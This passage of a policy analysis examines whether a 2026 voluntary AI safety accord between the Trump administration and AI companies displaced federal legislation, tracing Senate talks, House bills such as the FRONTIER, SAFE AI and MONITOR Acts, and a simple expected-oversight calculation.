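A federal law looked possible in early September. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised concerns on 9 September. By 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the law should go. On 15 September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three proposals from senators, none with a timetable for a vote: Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence.

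A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections, and probably also in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. He thought only something as modest as his own bill could pass soon. That bill would require an emergency "kill switch" under the companies' control.

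House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Early on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled and that the committee would not act before the elections. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that he was frustrated by the delay. Trump and the companies signed the accord later that day.

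The signing therefore cannot have stalled the talks. Cruz blamed disagreement between the parties and Kennedy thought the calendar left no time to pass a law, and both problems were visible two weeks before the signing. Any critics of voluntary commitments who blame the accord for Congress's inaction in September have the order of events wrong.

Displacement could still have happened less directly. The White House must have prepared the accord before the 29th, and a senator who knew it was coming had less reason to compromise. The pre-release reviews had also been under way since the summer, so some senators may have thought the executive branch was already handling the problem. Neither possibility fits especially well with what Cruz and Kennedy said, though they may not have given all their reasons.

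Cruz also blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner on the day of the signing. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had proposed pre-release safety testing in July as part of a larger package. Whether the accord displaced the bill depends on why Cruz blocked it. If he did so because the companies had just promised to police themselves, this would be one of the clearest cases of displacement on record. If he objected to the bill's contents or wanted his own bill to go first, the accord made no difference. The timing alone does not show which explanation is right, and when he discussed his own bill that morning, he talked about the lack of agreement between the parties.

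Another possible explanation is that Trump's resistance to new AI safety rules led to both the weak accord and the lack of a law, and neither caused the other. Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a president's veto, so a strict bill was unlikely to become law whether or not companies promised anything. The economic models predict that companies will offer little when a law is unlikely, which is consistent with the accord's lack of penalties and standards.

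### How much displacement would matter

The accord could also have reduced the chance of a law after September. The harm from that would depend on the quality of the audits the companies buy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a federal law would provide 10 units of oversight and had a 30% chance of passing within two years, so the public could expect 3 units. Now suppose the accord cuts the chance to 25%, and the law would replace the accord's audits if it passed.

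If the audits are thorough and worth 2 units, the public can expect 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 units, so it gains from the accord. If the audits are narrow and worth only 0.5 units, it can expect just under 2.9, slightly less than before. The details the accord leaves open, such as who may audit and what they may see, therefore determine how much displacement can occur before the public is worse off.

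### Tougher bills after the accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had been working on a broader law since before the summer's break-ins. They first published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum.

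Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they and four other members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports.

Congress had a bill to require audits two months before the companies promised to hire auditors, which fits the theory that companies make promises under the threat of a law. In the accord, they chose the audits but accepted no duty to publish reports. They were also under other pressure, because the summer's incidents had embarrassed several signatories and OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its own safety tests.

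In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, one of the signatories, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation.

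Hashim's argument is about a weak law displacing stronger oversight. This may be harder to undo than displacement by a voluntary promise, because legislators who have just passed an AI safety act can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem and may not want to reopen it for years. But a modest law in one state does not always limit the next, since Illinois added audits after California and New York had removed them from their own bills. Anthropic's draft also complicates a simple version of the critics' argument, in which companies signed the accord to avoid legislation. A company with that motive would have little reason to draft a bill unless it feared that Congress would otherwise pass something stricter.

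By early December the proposals in Congress had become stricter. Hashim and colleagues describe two new ones as the strongest and most comprehensive to date. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the draft Obernolte and Trahan published before the summer would have done so for three years. MONITOR goes furthest, requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. Together the bills contain much of what the coalition had asked the Senate for in September.

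These bills count against the strongest form of the displacement claim. If promises took AI safety off the agenda, we would expect fewer and weaker bills after the accord, but the opposite happened. MONITOR resembles codification because it would make the administration's informal reviews a legal requirement. A company that has already submitted its models for review will find it harder to argue that reviews are impractical.

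The bills are much weaker evidence about whether a law will pass. A handful of members can write a bill, and they are the members least likely to find the companies' promises sufficient. If the promises reduce support for a law, they would do so among undecided colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so ten wavering senators who decide that the accord is enough can defeat a bill even while its sponsors are making it stricter. Other things also changed that autumn. OpenAI disclosed more incidents in October, and the elections took place in November, so the sponsors might have written even tougher bills, or found more support for them, if the companies had promised nothing.

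The contents of any eventual law would be better evidence of the accord's effect than the number of bills. The survey experiments suggest that promises may help a law that matches them and hurt one that goes further. If that is happening here, Congress will be inclined to require the accord's four layers but drop the government's power to block a model, as California kept the duty to publish a framework but dropped audits. If a law passes with that power intact, the accord will have done little to displace stronger oversight.

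Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. By then, the companies should be able to tell undecided members that they have hired auditors, but they may not yet have a finished audit to show.
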